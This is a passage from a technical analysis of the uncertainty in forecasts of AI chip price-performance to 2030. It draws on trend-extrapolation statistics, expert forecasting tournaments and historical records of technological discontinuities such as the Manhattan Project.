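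With θ at 0.63, the model passed the test comfortably, as about a fifth of the simulated datasets had errors at least as far from the curve as the real ones. The test rejected 0.25 and rejected zero even more strongly, since squared errors were about twice as large as the model without carry-over predicts. Errors also grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, so old data seem to be worth keeping.

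They plotted the two tails separately, one for forecasts that were too optimistic about progress and one for forecasts that were too pessimistic. Both followed the curve fairly well. The clearest departure was at horizons beyond 11 years, where progress tended to be slower than forecast. This is mildly reassuring for someone worried about the upper tail of price-performance. However, the statistical test compares cumulative probabilities, which are all close to 0 or 1 in the far tails, so even a serious misfit at the 99th percentile would hardly affect the result.

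The sample also represents AI chips poorly. Nearly three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals, such as styrene and ammonia. Only five improved by more than about 12% a year in log terms: transistors, DRAM (a type of computer memory), hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose, and probably makes the test understate the risk of disappointing progress.

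The method has continued to perform well since, at least for energy. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, use it to set their error ranges and report that renewable costs have typically stayed within its 95% intervals. Farmer helped develop the method, so this isn't an independent check. The usual alternative is to ask experts, whose record is worse. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which forecasts from past cost data outperformed expert judgement on energy technologies.

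### Forecasting from cumulative production

Time itself doesn't make chips cheaper, so it might seem better to forecast from production. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. That percentage is the learning rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, rebuilt the random walk around this rule:

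change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

For solar panels, they estimate ω at −0.38. Doubling production multiplies cost by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, so the learning rate is 23%.

They tested the rule on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Wright's law did only slightly better than forecasting from time, even though they gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly. The errors from the two methods usually had the same sign and a similar size.

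The reason is that cumulative production tends to grow at a steady exponential rate. A good or bad year changes a running total much less than it changes that year's output. If output grows about 10% a year, and its growth rate varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output varies by only about 2 points. The log of cumulative production then rises almost linearly with time, so ω times its growth rate gives nearly the same drift as the time trend. For transistors, ω is −0.849 and log cumulative production grew by 0.582 a year, which implies a drift of −0.494. Lafond and colleagues measured −0.498 directly.

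The two rules give different forecasts when production growth changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps following its past trend over time. Wright's law gives $12 to $15, because deployment must eventually slow. At recent growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the choice between the two rules an open question.

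AI chips have the same problem in a more extreme form. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, nearly tripling each year. Five more years at that pace would bring it to about $9 trillion a quarter. Purchases therefore have to grow more slowly, and under Wright's law price-performance would then improve more slowly than it did from 2023 to 2025. This modestly favors the lower of the two baseline rates, 32% a year.

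It is only modest because nobody knows which production to count. Chip designers might learn from every chip ever made, only from AI chips, or only from their own products. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines the same choice for water electrolysis equipment and finds that defensible choices lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

Wright's law also gives less certain forecasts when production grows unusually fast. In Lafond and colleagues' formula, the term for estimation error grows with the square of the ratio of future to past production growth. If a programme doubled the growth rate of cumulative production, that term would quadruple, and the bracket in the worked case would rise from 7.8 to 16.1. This calculation assumes that production causes costs to fall, which Lafond and colleagues stress nobody has established. For the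 baseline, which contains no new programme, forecasting from time is simpler and about as accurate.

### The spread of M

The horizon for M is five years. The median comes from two published growth rates rather than a yearly series, so m has to be a rough measure of how much evidence they contain. Setting m to 9 counts the yearly changes from 2016, when Nvidia launched the P100, to 2025. The standard error of the estimated drift is then 0.3 ÷ √9, or 0.1 a year, which adds up to 0.5 over five years. In logarithms, the two baseline values of M, 4.0 and 7.3, are each 0.3 from the median, so the spread already accounts for uncertainty about which one to use.

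The value of 0.3 for K is an assumption. In Epoch AI's figures, average price-performance rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025, and the spread of those two changes gives a similar K of 0.31. But these are only two observations, and under the model they are compatible with any true K from 0.16 to about 5.

Related technologies are a better guide. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors, 0.29 for laser diodes, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. They also find that faster progress tends to be noisier. Their straight-line fit between speed and noise implies a K of 0.28 for a technology that improves 40% a year, while an alternative curve fitted to the same data implies 0.23. The t distribution is still appropriate for a borrowed value because it treats K as about as uncertain as an estimate from nine observations.

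The square root of 7.8 is 2.79, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.84. The 95th percentile of the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom is 1.86, so the 95th percentile of M is e^(0.84 × 1.86) = 4.7 times the median, or about 26. The 99th percentile is 11.3 times the median, or about 61. The table shows how the results change with each input.

| K | m | θ | 95th percentile ÷ median | 99th percentile ÷ median | Chance that M exceeds 20 | Chance that M exceeds 50 |
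|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| **0.30** | **9** | **0** | **4.7** | **11.3** | **8%** | **1.4%** |
| 0.45 | 9 | 0 | 10.3 | 37.9 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 0 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 9 | 0.63 | 7.5 | 23.3 | 13% | 4% |

K has by far the largest effect. It is in the exponent, so doubling it squares the ratio of any percentile to the median, which is why 3.4 becomes 11.3. The range in the table is wide but plausible. Solar panels have a K of 0.15, although they improve much more slowly than chips, and only DNA sequencing has a K above 0.45 in Farmer and Lafond's data. Raising K from 0.15 to 0.45 increases the chance that M exceeds 50 from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 18.

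More data helps less. A record of 20 yearly changes, slightly longer than the one for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (which starts in 2007), would lower the 99th percentile of M from 61 to 36. Most of that drop comes from a better estimate of K rather than of the drift. A forecaster with a day to improve this baseline should therefore work on K, for instance by building a yearly price series for AI chips back to 2016.

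The choice of θ is the most debatable part of the baseline. The pooled test rejected zero, and using 0.63 instead would put the 95th and 99th percentiles of M at about 41 and 126. But Farmer and Lafond's separate estimates for hardware are much lower: 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM and −0.15 for hard disks. The worked case therefore keeps θ at zero, which is simpler but probably makes the spread somewhat too narrow. The last row of the table is a reasonable alternative for readers who trust the pooled test more than three short hardware records.

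The baseline puts the 5th percentile of M at 1.1, which would mean almost no progress in five years. Even without a new programme, it gives about a 0.2% chance that M exceeds 139, which corresponds to a thousandfold improvement in seven years.

Some of that room comes from past breaks in other technologies. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their cost records contain several clear ones, and they fitted their curve to data that included the resulting forecast errors. The yearly noise in the hardware records also includes any sudden jumps in those technologies. Because the baseline already includes roughly the average effect of past breaks, including any that public money helped to cause, adding a separate allowance for ordinary breaks would count them twice.

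## Finding out why the upper tail of such forecasts is unreliable

The baseline gets its 1.4% chance that M exceeds 50 by extending a curve well past the observations behind it, and other curves fit a short record about equally well. The baseline uses a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which puts the 75th percentile of M at 9.8. With the same median and scale, a normal curve puts it at 9.5 and a t distribution with three degrees of freedom puts it at 10.3. Ten or twenty years of prices would be too few to distinguish these curves. Yet the chance that M exceeds 50 is 0.4% under the normal curve and 3.8% under the t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

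### Counting rare events in a short record

Suppose price-performance has a 1% chance each year of an extraordinary jump. A 20-year record then has an 82% chance of containing no jumps, and a forecaster who counts past jumps will estimate the yearly probability at zero. If the record contains one jump, the estimate will be 5%, so no count from 20 years can give the right answer. A record without jumps is also weak evidence that they are rare, because an event with a yearly chance of 14% still has a 5% chance of not happening in 20 years. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 years without a jump.

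The shortage is worse than this because M covers five years, and twenty yearly changes contain only four separate five-year periods. Moving the start forward one year at a time would give 16 periods, but neighbouring periods would share four of their five years, so a single exceptional year would raise up to five of them.

Adding more chips to the dataset doesn't lengthen the record either. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 models, but they all came out between 2006 and 2021, which gives 15 yearly changes. The extra models help establish each year's average but are little help in estimating how far it could jump the next year.

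### What extreme value theory would need

Statisticians have a standard tool for rare events, which flood engineers use to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year flood from a much shorter record. Extreme value theory sets aside the ordinary observations and fits a curve only to the exceedances, the observations above a high threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which an observation X exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

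P(X > u + y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability falls by the same proportion with each equal increase in y. A positive ξ makes very large excesses much more likely, and a negative ξ means that no observation can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. Multiplying the result by the share of observations above the threshold gives the overall probability.

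To apply this to AI chips, let X be the yearly change in the logarithm of price-performance and let the threshold be a doubling within one year. Suppose one year in ten exceeds this threshold and σ is 0.15, roughly what the baseline's K of 0.3 implies. The table shows the growth the formula gives for rarer years.

| Shape ξ | Growth in a 1-in-100 year | Growth in a 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|
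| −0.5 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0 | 2.8-fold | 4.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.8-fold | 30-fold |

The answer depends almost entirely on ξ, which a short record cannot determine. If the threshold keeps the top tenth of observations, ten yearly changes provide one exceedance and twenty provide only two from which to estimate both σ and ξ. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. With k at 2 and ξ near zero, this is 0.7, so an estimate of zero is consistent with true values of −0.5 and 0.5. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula doesn't hold for samples this small. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 exceedances, or a thousand years of data.

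Lowering the threshold to include the top half of 20 yearly changes would keep ten points and reduce the standard error to about 0.3. But the fitted curve would then describe ordinary good years, and the theory holds only for high thresholds. Monthly prices would not help much either. They would turn 20 years into 240 observations, but the large jumps would still come from the same few changes of chip generation.

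Pooling data across technologies is more promising. Farmer and Lafond note that their cost records are often only 15 or 20 points long. If all 53 records were that long, they would contain about 750 to 1,000 yearly changes, enough for 75 to 100 exceedances. A forecaster could then estimate ξ fairly well if chips have the same tail shape as the other technologies in the sample, most of which are chemicals. The two exceedances from chips are too few to check that assumption.

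### What a longer record would still miss

More years of data would help only if the future resembled them. An Apollo-scale programme for AI hardware would be new, and its absence so far is weak evidence about how likely one is. If such a programme had a 5% chance of starting each year, a ten-year record would still have a 60% chance of containing none. The record also can't be used to estimate a programme's effect, because it contains no case to measure. The fitted K describes only the variation that arose from the investments people made.

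Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If half of all such programmes stayed secret throughout, the chance of ten years with no publicly known programme would rise from 60% to 78%. Similarly, Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased training run was already 2 to 8 times the size of the one behind AlphaStar, a game-playing system from DeepMind, and she expected a delay between finishing a run and publishing it. Secret chips would also distort the measurement of M, because Epoch's average relies on public evidence and would miss a chip that a government used only for itself.

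Investment can also respond to the forecast. Suppose that M will be 4 without a programme and 8 with one, and that a government funds the programme only if it expects M to be below 6. Publishing either number as the forecast makes it wrong, because the government responds to a forecast of 4 by funding the programme, which raises M to 8, and to a forecast of 8 by not funding it, which leaves M at 4. Suppose instead that the chance of funding falls in a straight line from 100% when the forecast's average is 4 to zero when it is 8. Then the only forecast that stays true after publication gives each outcome a 50% chance, and its average is 6, a value that M never takes.

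A race between governments could have the opposite effect. If a forecast of rapid progress abroad frightened a government into investing, either 4 or 8 could come true, depending on which one the forecaster published. Past prices are of little use for estimating either response, because people had already read the forecasts of the time and we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

Finally, the 24 chips in Epoch's series are far fewer than 24 independent pieces of evidence. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the AI chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. If each pair of chips has errors with a correlation ρ, the variance of their simple average is

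σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

where σ² is now the variance of a single chip's error and n is the number of chips. With 24 chips and a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as reliable as that of about two independent chips. Weighting by spending reduces the number again, because NVIDIA's two Blackwell products took 79% of spending at the end of 2025.

The effect on the tail is much larger. Suppose five chips each have a 5% chance of tripling in price-performance. The chance that all five triple is about 1 in 3 million if the causes are unrelated, but 5% if the cause is a cheaper manufacturing process that all five share. A shared cause can also worsen price-performance, as a war over Taiwan could by raising the price of nearly every chip in the series at once.

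### How far the historical reply reaches

Farmer and Lafond anticipate the objection that trends can break. They reply that the breaks in their records are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". The test on 53 technologies supports them, and it didn't require knowing why a particular cost rose or fell.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks extrapolation is hopeless, and it justifies using the baseline for the middle of the distribution. It probably justifies the 95th percentile too, though with less confidence. If each record had 20 points, the 53 technologies would contain about 160 separate five-year periods. About eight of these should exceed a correct 95th percentile, but only one or two should exceed a correct 99th. We can't tell from one or two cases, most likely from chemicals, whether the 99th percentile of M should be 61 or 126.

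The reply doesn't cover an investment much larger than those behind the records. Farmer and Lafond expect that methods using data on production, patents or research spending would improve on theirs, and of these, a programme would most directly change research spending. They also recommend using expert opinion alongside their method, although experts may share the same information, copy each other or have a stake in the answer.

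### A tournament's forecast of hardware prices

Experts can at least think about programmes that have never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). One question was what the lowest price of 1 GFLOPS (a billion floating-point operations per second) on a widely used processor would be, in 2021 dollars, at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

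*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) analyses the answers of 31 to 32 superforecasters, who each gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile. It expresses the results in FLOP per dollar, the number of operations a dollar buys over a chip's working life. For example, a GFLOPS bought for 10 cents and run for three years provides about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90% range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the current value was already above that range.

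Most of this error was probably in the starting value, not in a failure to foresee rapid progress. The top of the superforecasters' range is 2.1 times the median. The baseline method would put its 95th percentile two years ahead at 2.4 times the median, so the superforecasters allowed for nearly as much change as a statistical model would. One team acknowledged in its written rationale that five of its eight forecasters used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, and they predicted future prices worse than those already available.

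Old price tables can be wrong in the other direction too. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* calls one table of historical GFLOPS prices "dubious" because many of its claims lack support. The table's 2015 price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find.

The question's wording also matters because it specified a chip's initial retail price, and large companies pay less. Hadshar cites Cotra's estimate that they get computing two to three times cheaper, and thinks this discount explains most of the gap between the superforecasters' figure and Cotra's 2022 figure for 2025, which was 3.8 × 10¹⁸. But the gap is a factor of 5.4, so the discount still leaves a factor of about two to three. One more year of progress explains some of the rest.

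The 90% range can also mislead, because its ends are the median of the individual 5th percentiles and the median of the individual 95th percentiles. Suppose three people give 90% ranges of 1 to 2, 4 to 8 and 16 to 32. Taking medians gives a range of 4 to 8, which is the same as the second person's. Giving each person's whole distribution equal weight would produce a 90% range from about 1.1 to 28. Medians reduce the influence of careless answers, but they also discard disagreement, which is some of the best evidence about a tail.

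### The mega-project that appears under spending

Hadshar's summary of the teams' rationales lists a national or international mega-project as a reason for higher spending on the largest AI experiment. One team compared such a project to the Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the ITER fusion reactor, and considered the probability that one would eventually appear "not small". The team also mentioned competition between the United States and China.

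The summary's arguments about hardware prices include no such project. The reasons it gives that computing could become much cheaper include optical and quantum computing, three-dimensional circuits, a return to an older and faster trend, and help from advanced AI. Governments appear in those arguments mainly as a cause of higher prices, through a war over Taiwan or the decades it might take to move chip manufacturing to the United States.

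A forecaster might have considered a hardware programme without writing it down, and a summary can omit a minor argument. Still, the pattern is reason to doubt that the tournament's 95th percentiles include the chance of a programme. The teams also had no reason to mention a mega-project in their price forecasts unless they expected it to improve chips or factories.

### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's forecasts show how uncertain the starting value can be even for someone who has studied it closely. In 2020 she put price-performance in 2025 at 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Two years later she raised this estimate by a factor of 9.5, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

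As Hadshar documents, Cotra gave three reasons. She had used NVIDIA's V100 as her reference chip, although the newer A100 provided two to three times as much performance per dollar. She had used public rental prices, which were two to three times what large companies paid. She had assumed that programs achieve about a third of a chip's peak speed, but that share had risen to about half. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by 6 to 13.5. They mostly concern what chips could do and what buyers paid at the time, not a faster rate of future progress.

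M is less exposed to this kind of error because it is a ratio. A mistake about discounts cancels out if it changes the 2025 and 2030 values by the same factor.

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years from 2025. The tournament's medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving time of 4.1 years. The table converts these halving times into five-year multiples. The superforecasters' range comes from connecting the low ends of their 2024 and 2050 ranges, then doing the same with the high ends.

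| Forecast | Years for the price to halve | Multiple in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Superforecasters, median | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters, fastest end of range | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Superforecasters, slowest end of range | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Median of the worked case | 2.1 | 5.4 |

Even the fastest end of the superforecasters' range is below the median of M. A 26-year average can be slow even if the first five years are fast, which weakens this evidence against the baseline. The tournament question also left out improvements specific to AI. Cotra expected specialised chips to bring a one-off gain of about six times within five to ten years. A factor of two would come from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and the rest from keeping memory closer to the arithmetic, because moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU. The main disagreement about the long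 run was whether technologies such as optical computing would make computing much cheaper.

Cotra called her hardware forecasts the ones in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and said that she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's technical forecasts. The tournament did not make up for this lack of expert input, because only five or six AI specialists answered the relevant questions.

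### How other expert forecasts turned out

Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions, has asked several questions about hardware prices, and its forecasts on two of them missed in the opposite direction from the tournament's. Both questions belong to *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, which concerned the score per dollar of the best-value graphics cards on a graphics benchmark. For one date, 74 forecasters produced a median of 63.9 and a middle half from 60.8 to 67.6, and the result was 40.8. For another date, the forecast had a median of 68.1 and only a 2% chance of a score below 40, and the result was below 40. These cards aren't AI chips, and the two questions are so similar that they count as little more than one failure. But the second shows that an outcome given a 2% chance can happen on a question about hardware prices.

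*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found the same tendency in a wider analysis of 69 resolved questions, from a set commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy with prizes for forecasters. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress in computing, a category that included the performance per dollar of the top GPU and the total speed of the world's 500 leading supercomputers. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, only one in five of those misses would fall below the 10th percentile. This result pools all the question categories and concerns the lower tail, so it is more a warning about narrow ranges in general than a measurement of the upper tail of price-performance.

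Forecasts of total computing have been too low. The median forecast for one date on Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, and the result was 321,000, about 19 times as much. A petaFLOPS-day is the computing done in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. Larger budgets can produce a miss of that size without any improvement in price-performance, so the miss isn't evidence that the tail of M should be wider.

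Some price questions never produce a usable result. Metaculus collected predictions from 47 people for *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), then had to resolve it as ambiguous. Other questions have too few forecasters to mean much. Only six people have answered Metaculus' *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024), which compares a $400 NVIDIA card in December 2030 with the RTX 4060, whose performance is set at 100. Their median is 241, with a middle half from 183 to 329 and a 0.6% chance of exceeding 1,000. The upper quartile is 1.4 times the median, compared with 1.8 times for M, so their range is much narrower than the baseline's.

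The overall results of the 2022 tournament don't show that experts forecast better than simple models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. Individual forecasters beat neither a forecast of no change nor an extrapolation of the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the extrapolated trend. This agrees with what Meng and colleagues found for energy technologies.

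The errors went in both directions. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. But hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts in the field $3.50. A forecaster therefore can't correct expert tails by always moving them in the same direction. The simple models also had an advantage, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a model that ignores rare breaks will usually score well over a few years.

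### Using experts for the tail of M

The tournament did not ask for percentiles above the 95th, so a 1-in-100 forecast requires assuming a curve. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 2.1 times their median. Extending it with a normal curve puts the 99th percentile at 2.9 times the median, while a t distribution with three degrees of freedom puts it at 4.4 times. Asking forecasters for the 99th percentile directly would avoid this assumption, but nobody could check their answers quickly. Even if outcomes exceeded those percentiles 5% of the time instead of 1%, a set of 38 independent questions would have a 14% chance of containing no such outcome.

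None of these results gives a reliable way to correct the baseline's upper tail. The worked case therefore keeps its 1.4% chance that M exceeds 50, but treats anything from 0.04% to 6%, the range that different values of K produce, as compatible with the price record. Someone asked only for the 99th percentile of M may never think of a government programme, so expert judgement is likely to be more useful for narrower questions that past prices can't answer, such as whether a government will start a programme by 2028 and how much it would improve chips by 2030.

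## Estimating how often technology trends break

A forecaster can estimate how often extreme jumps happen by counting how often other technologies have departed from their trends, since chip prices alone can't show this. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and the speed of Atlantic crossings. For 20 of them, it reports at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and for 15 it reports a jump equal to at least a hundred years.

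The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events, since one event can move several trends. For 48 events, the earlier trend was too noisy, short or sparse for them to be sure that anything remarkable had happened. They called a jump robust when it clearly departed from an established trend. Only ten events produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

To convert a jump into years, the researchers first had to choose an earlier growth rate. As AI Impacts explains, they judged whether the record looked linear or exponential, then averaged the growth between two points on it. For explosives, the measure is power per kilogram relative to TNT. It rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder around the year 800 to 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. On an exponential trend, the jump is worth

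ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142] ≈ 6,800 years

The same 2,400-fold jump would equal only 23 years of progress on a trend that grows 40% a year. A hundred-year jump on that trend would require price-performance to rise about 400 trillion-fold. AI chips will therefore never have a "large" discontinuity in this sense while they keep improving at near their present rate.

### The ten events

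*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event and its likely causes. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on those descriptions. "New to the route" means that a technology already in use elsewhere crossed the Atlantic for the first time.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Jump as a factor | Jump in resources? | New physical principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
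| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Structure height | Over 1,000 | 4.8 | Unknown | No |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | 5 to 6 | Yes | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 32 | Unclear | New to the route |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 78 | Unclear | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 2.5 or 25 | Unclear | No |
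| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 4.1 | No | New to the route |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | 1.9 | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | 2,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | 35 | Unclear | New to the route |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | 2.7 | No | Yes |

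The Paris Gun has two factors because the earlier record was about 17 kilometres in the project's data but about a mile according to Grace.

The investigation's list clearly supports only two cases in which a jump in investment caused a jump in technology, although one reader recalled several. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be a good idea. It ran at a loss for years, so the investment produced a much larger ship but did not make transport cheaper. Nuclear weapons are the only case in which a large new investment clearly produced a new technology. Funding also affected when the second telegraph cable was laid, since Grace attributes most of the eight-year delay after the first to a lack of support.

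Thresholds explain at least two of the other jumps. Aircraft were getting faster every year, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liner. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted that jump.

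Discontinuities often come with lasting changes in growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose 0.41 kelvin per year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and 5.7 kelvin per year afterwards. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) adds that the first version of a technology usually has very little practical value and then improves quickly. For example, the first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for about a month. For M, this means a breakthrough in 2029 might have most of its effect after 2030.

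### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first nuclear weapons cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Besides this spending, Grace lists three features that might explain why the jump was so large. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and it releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive. A chain reaction requires a critical mass of material, which rules out very small first steps. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort.

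According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible until a few years before their use, so no government had considered the investment and rejected it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the United States started almost as soon as it realised a bomb was feasible. If governments had known for decades that a bomb was possible, some would probably have started earlier and more gradually. Chip companies already search hard for better designs, so a similar overlooked opportunity is less likely in AI hardware.

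The choice of measure matters even more. The closest equivalent to M here is explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares costs per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars:

- TNT in 1920 cost about $10,400.
- An additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton, from an anecdotal price of $25 million at the time (about $335 million in 2014 dollars) and a yield of 20,000 tons.
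- The average bomb cost about $111,000 per ton, which spreads a programme cost of $20 billion over nine bombs.

The programme that raised explosive power per kilogram 2,400-fold therefore seems to have made explosive energy 1.6 to 11 times more expensive at first. The comparison somewhat favours TNT, because its price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons implied about $400 per ton, 42 times cheaper than the additional bomb of 1946. But that plan came 67 years later, and some of its weapons may have been refurbished.

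The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that a strategic investment can create a new capability within a few years, but poor evidence that it can lower unit cost that quickly. A government might likewise pay for an extremely fast AI chip so expensive that M barely changes.

Other measures of value support this caution. AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity in the price of books after the printing press, the cost of ginning cotton, the overall cost of treating syphilis or the cost of explosives, although the data for all four were poor. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. AI Impacts suggests that people look harder for improvements in the things they care about most, and that there are many small improvements to find. Chip buyers care a great deal about price-performance.

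### Turning the counts into a yearly rate

AI Impacts reports that large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year per trend, or 0.2% for trends that had at least one. These figures are averages of the yearly rates for individual trends. Pooling all the years instead gives about 0.02%, apparently counting jumps of every size. With 88 jumps, that implies about 440,000 trend-years, most of them from millennia with hardly any data, so the pooled rate is of little use for a modern industry.

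In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, a sample not chosen for discontinuities. He read about each technology and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous, answering yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He classed 12 of the discontinuities as big, including those in aviation, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

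To get a yearly rate from this sample, Sempere measured how long each of the 12 technologies with a big discontinuity took to reach its first one, starting in 1750 or when the technology began, whichever was later. He left out printing, whose discontinuity came before 1750. The other 11 waits add up to 969 years, an average of 88, which corresponds to about 1.1% a year for technologies that eventually have a big discontinuity. Since only 12 of the 50 technologies had one, the rate for a technology chosen at random is 24% of that, or about 0.27% a year. Sempere also guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which lowers the rate to 0.09%.

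| Method | Chance per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, a third of big discontinuities | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| AI Impacts, all trends | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| AI Impacts, trends with at least one | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Sempere, all big discontinuities | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| Sempere, technologies known to have one | 1.1% | 5.5% |

If nothing else is known about a technology, a reasonable range is 0.1% to 0.3% a year. The last row applies only if a forecaster already knows that a big discontinuity will eventually come.

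Counting by data points instead of years gives a higher figure. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. If a new generation of AI chips arrives every two years, there will be 2.5 new points in the five years to 2030, which gives a 3.5% chance of such a jump. Yearly rates are probably the better guide for chips, because many of the historical records went decades without a new point, leaving more time for progress to build up before the next one.

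These rates still use AI Impacts' definition, which doesn't suit a fast trend. Counting the robust discontinuities by their factor is more useful. Of the 20, five were at least tenfold: the two telegraphs, the missile, nuclear weapons and some pellets launched into space in 1957. Since 14 large, robust discontinuities correspond to 0.1% a year, five correspond to roughly 0.04% a year, or 0.2% in five years. The baseline already gives a 1.4% chance that M exceeds 50, which is about nine times its median, so ordinary breaks don't justify raising that chance.

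Smaller jumps are harder to count. At least 12 of the 20 were threefold or more, a rate of about 0.09% a year. But the researchers would not have recorded a tripling on any trend that grows faster than about 12% a year, so the true rate of triplings in industries like chips could be much higher.

### Objections to the rate

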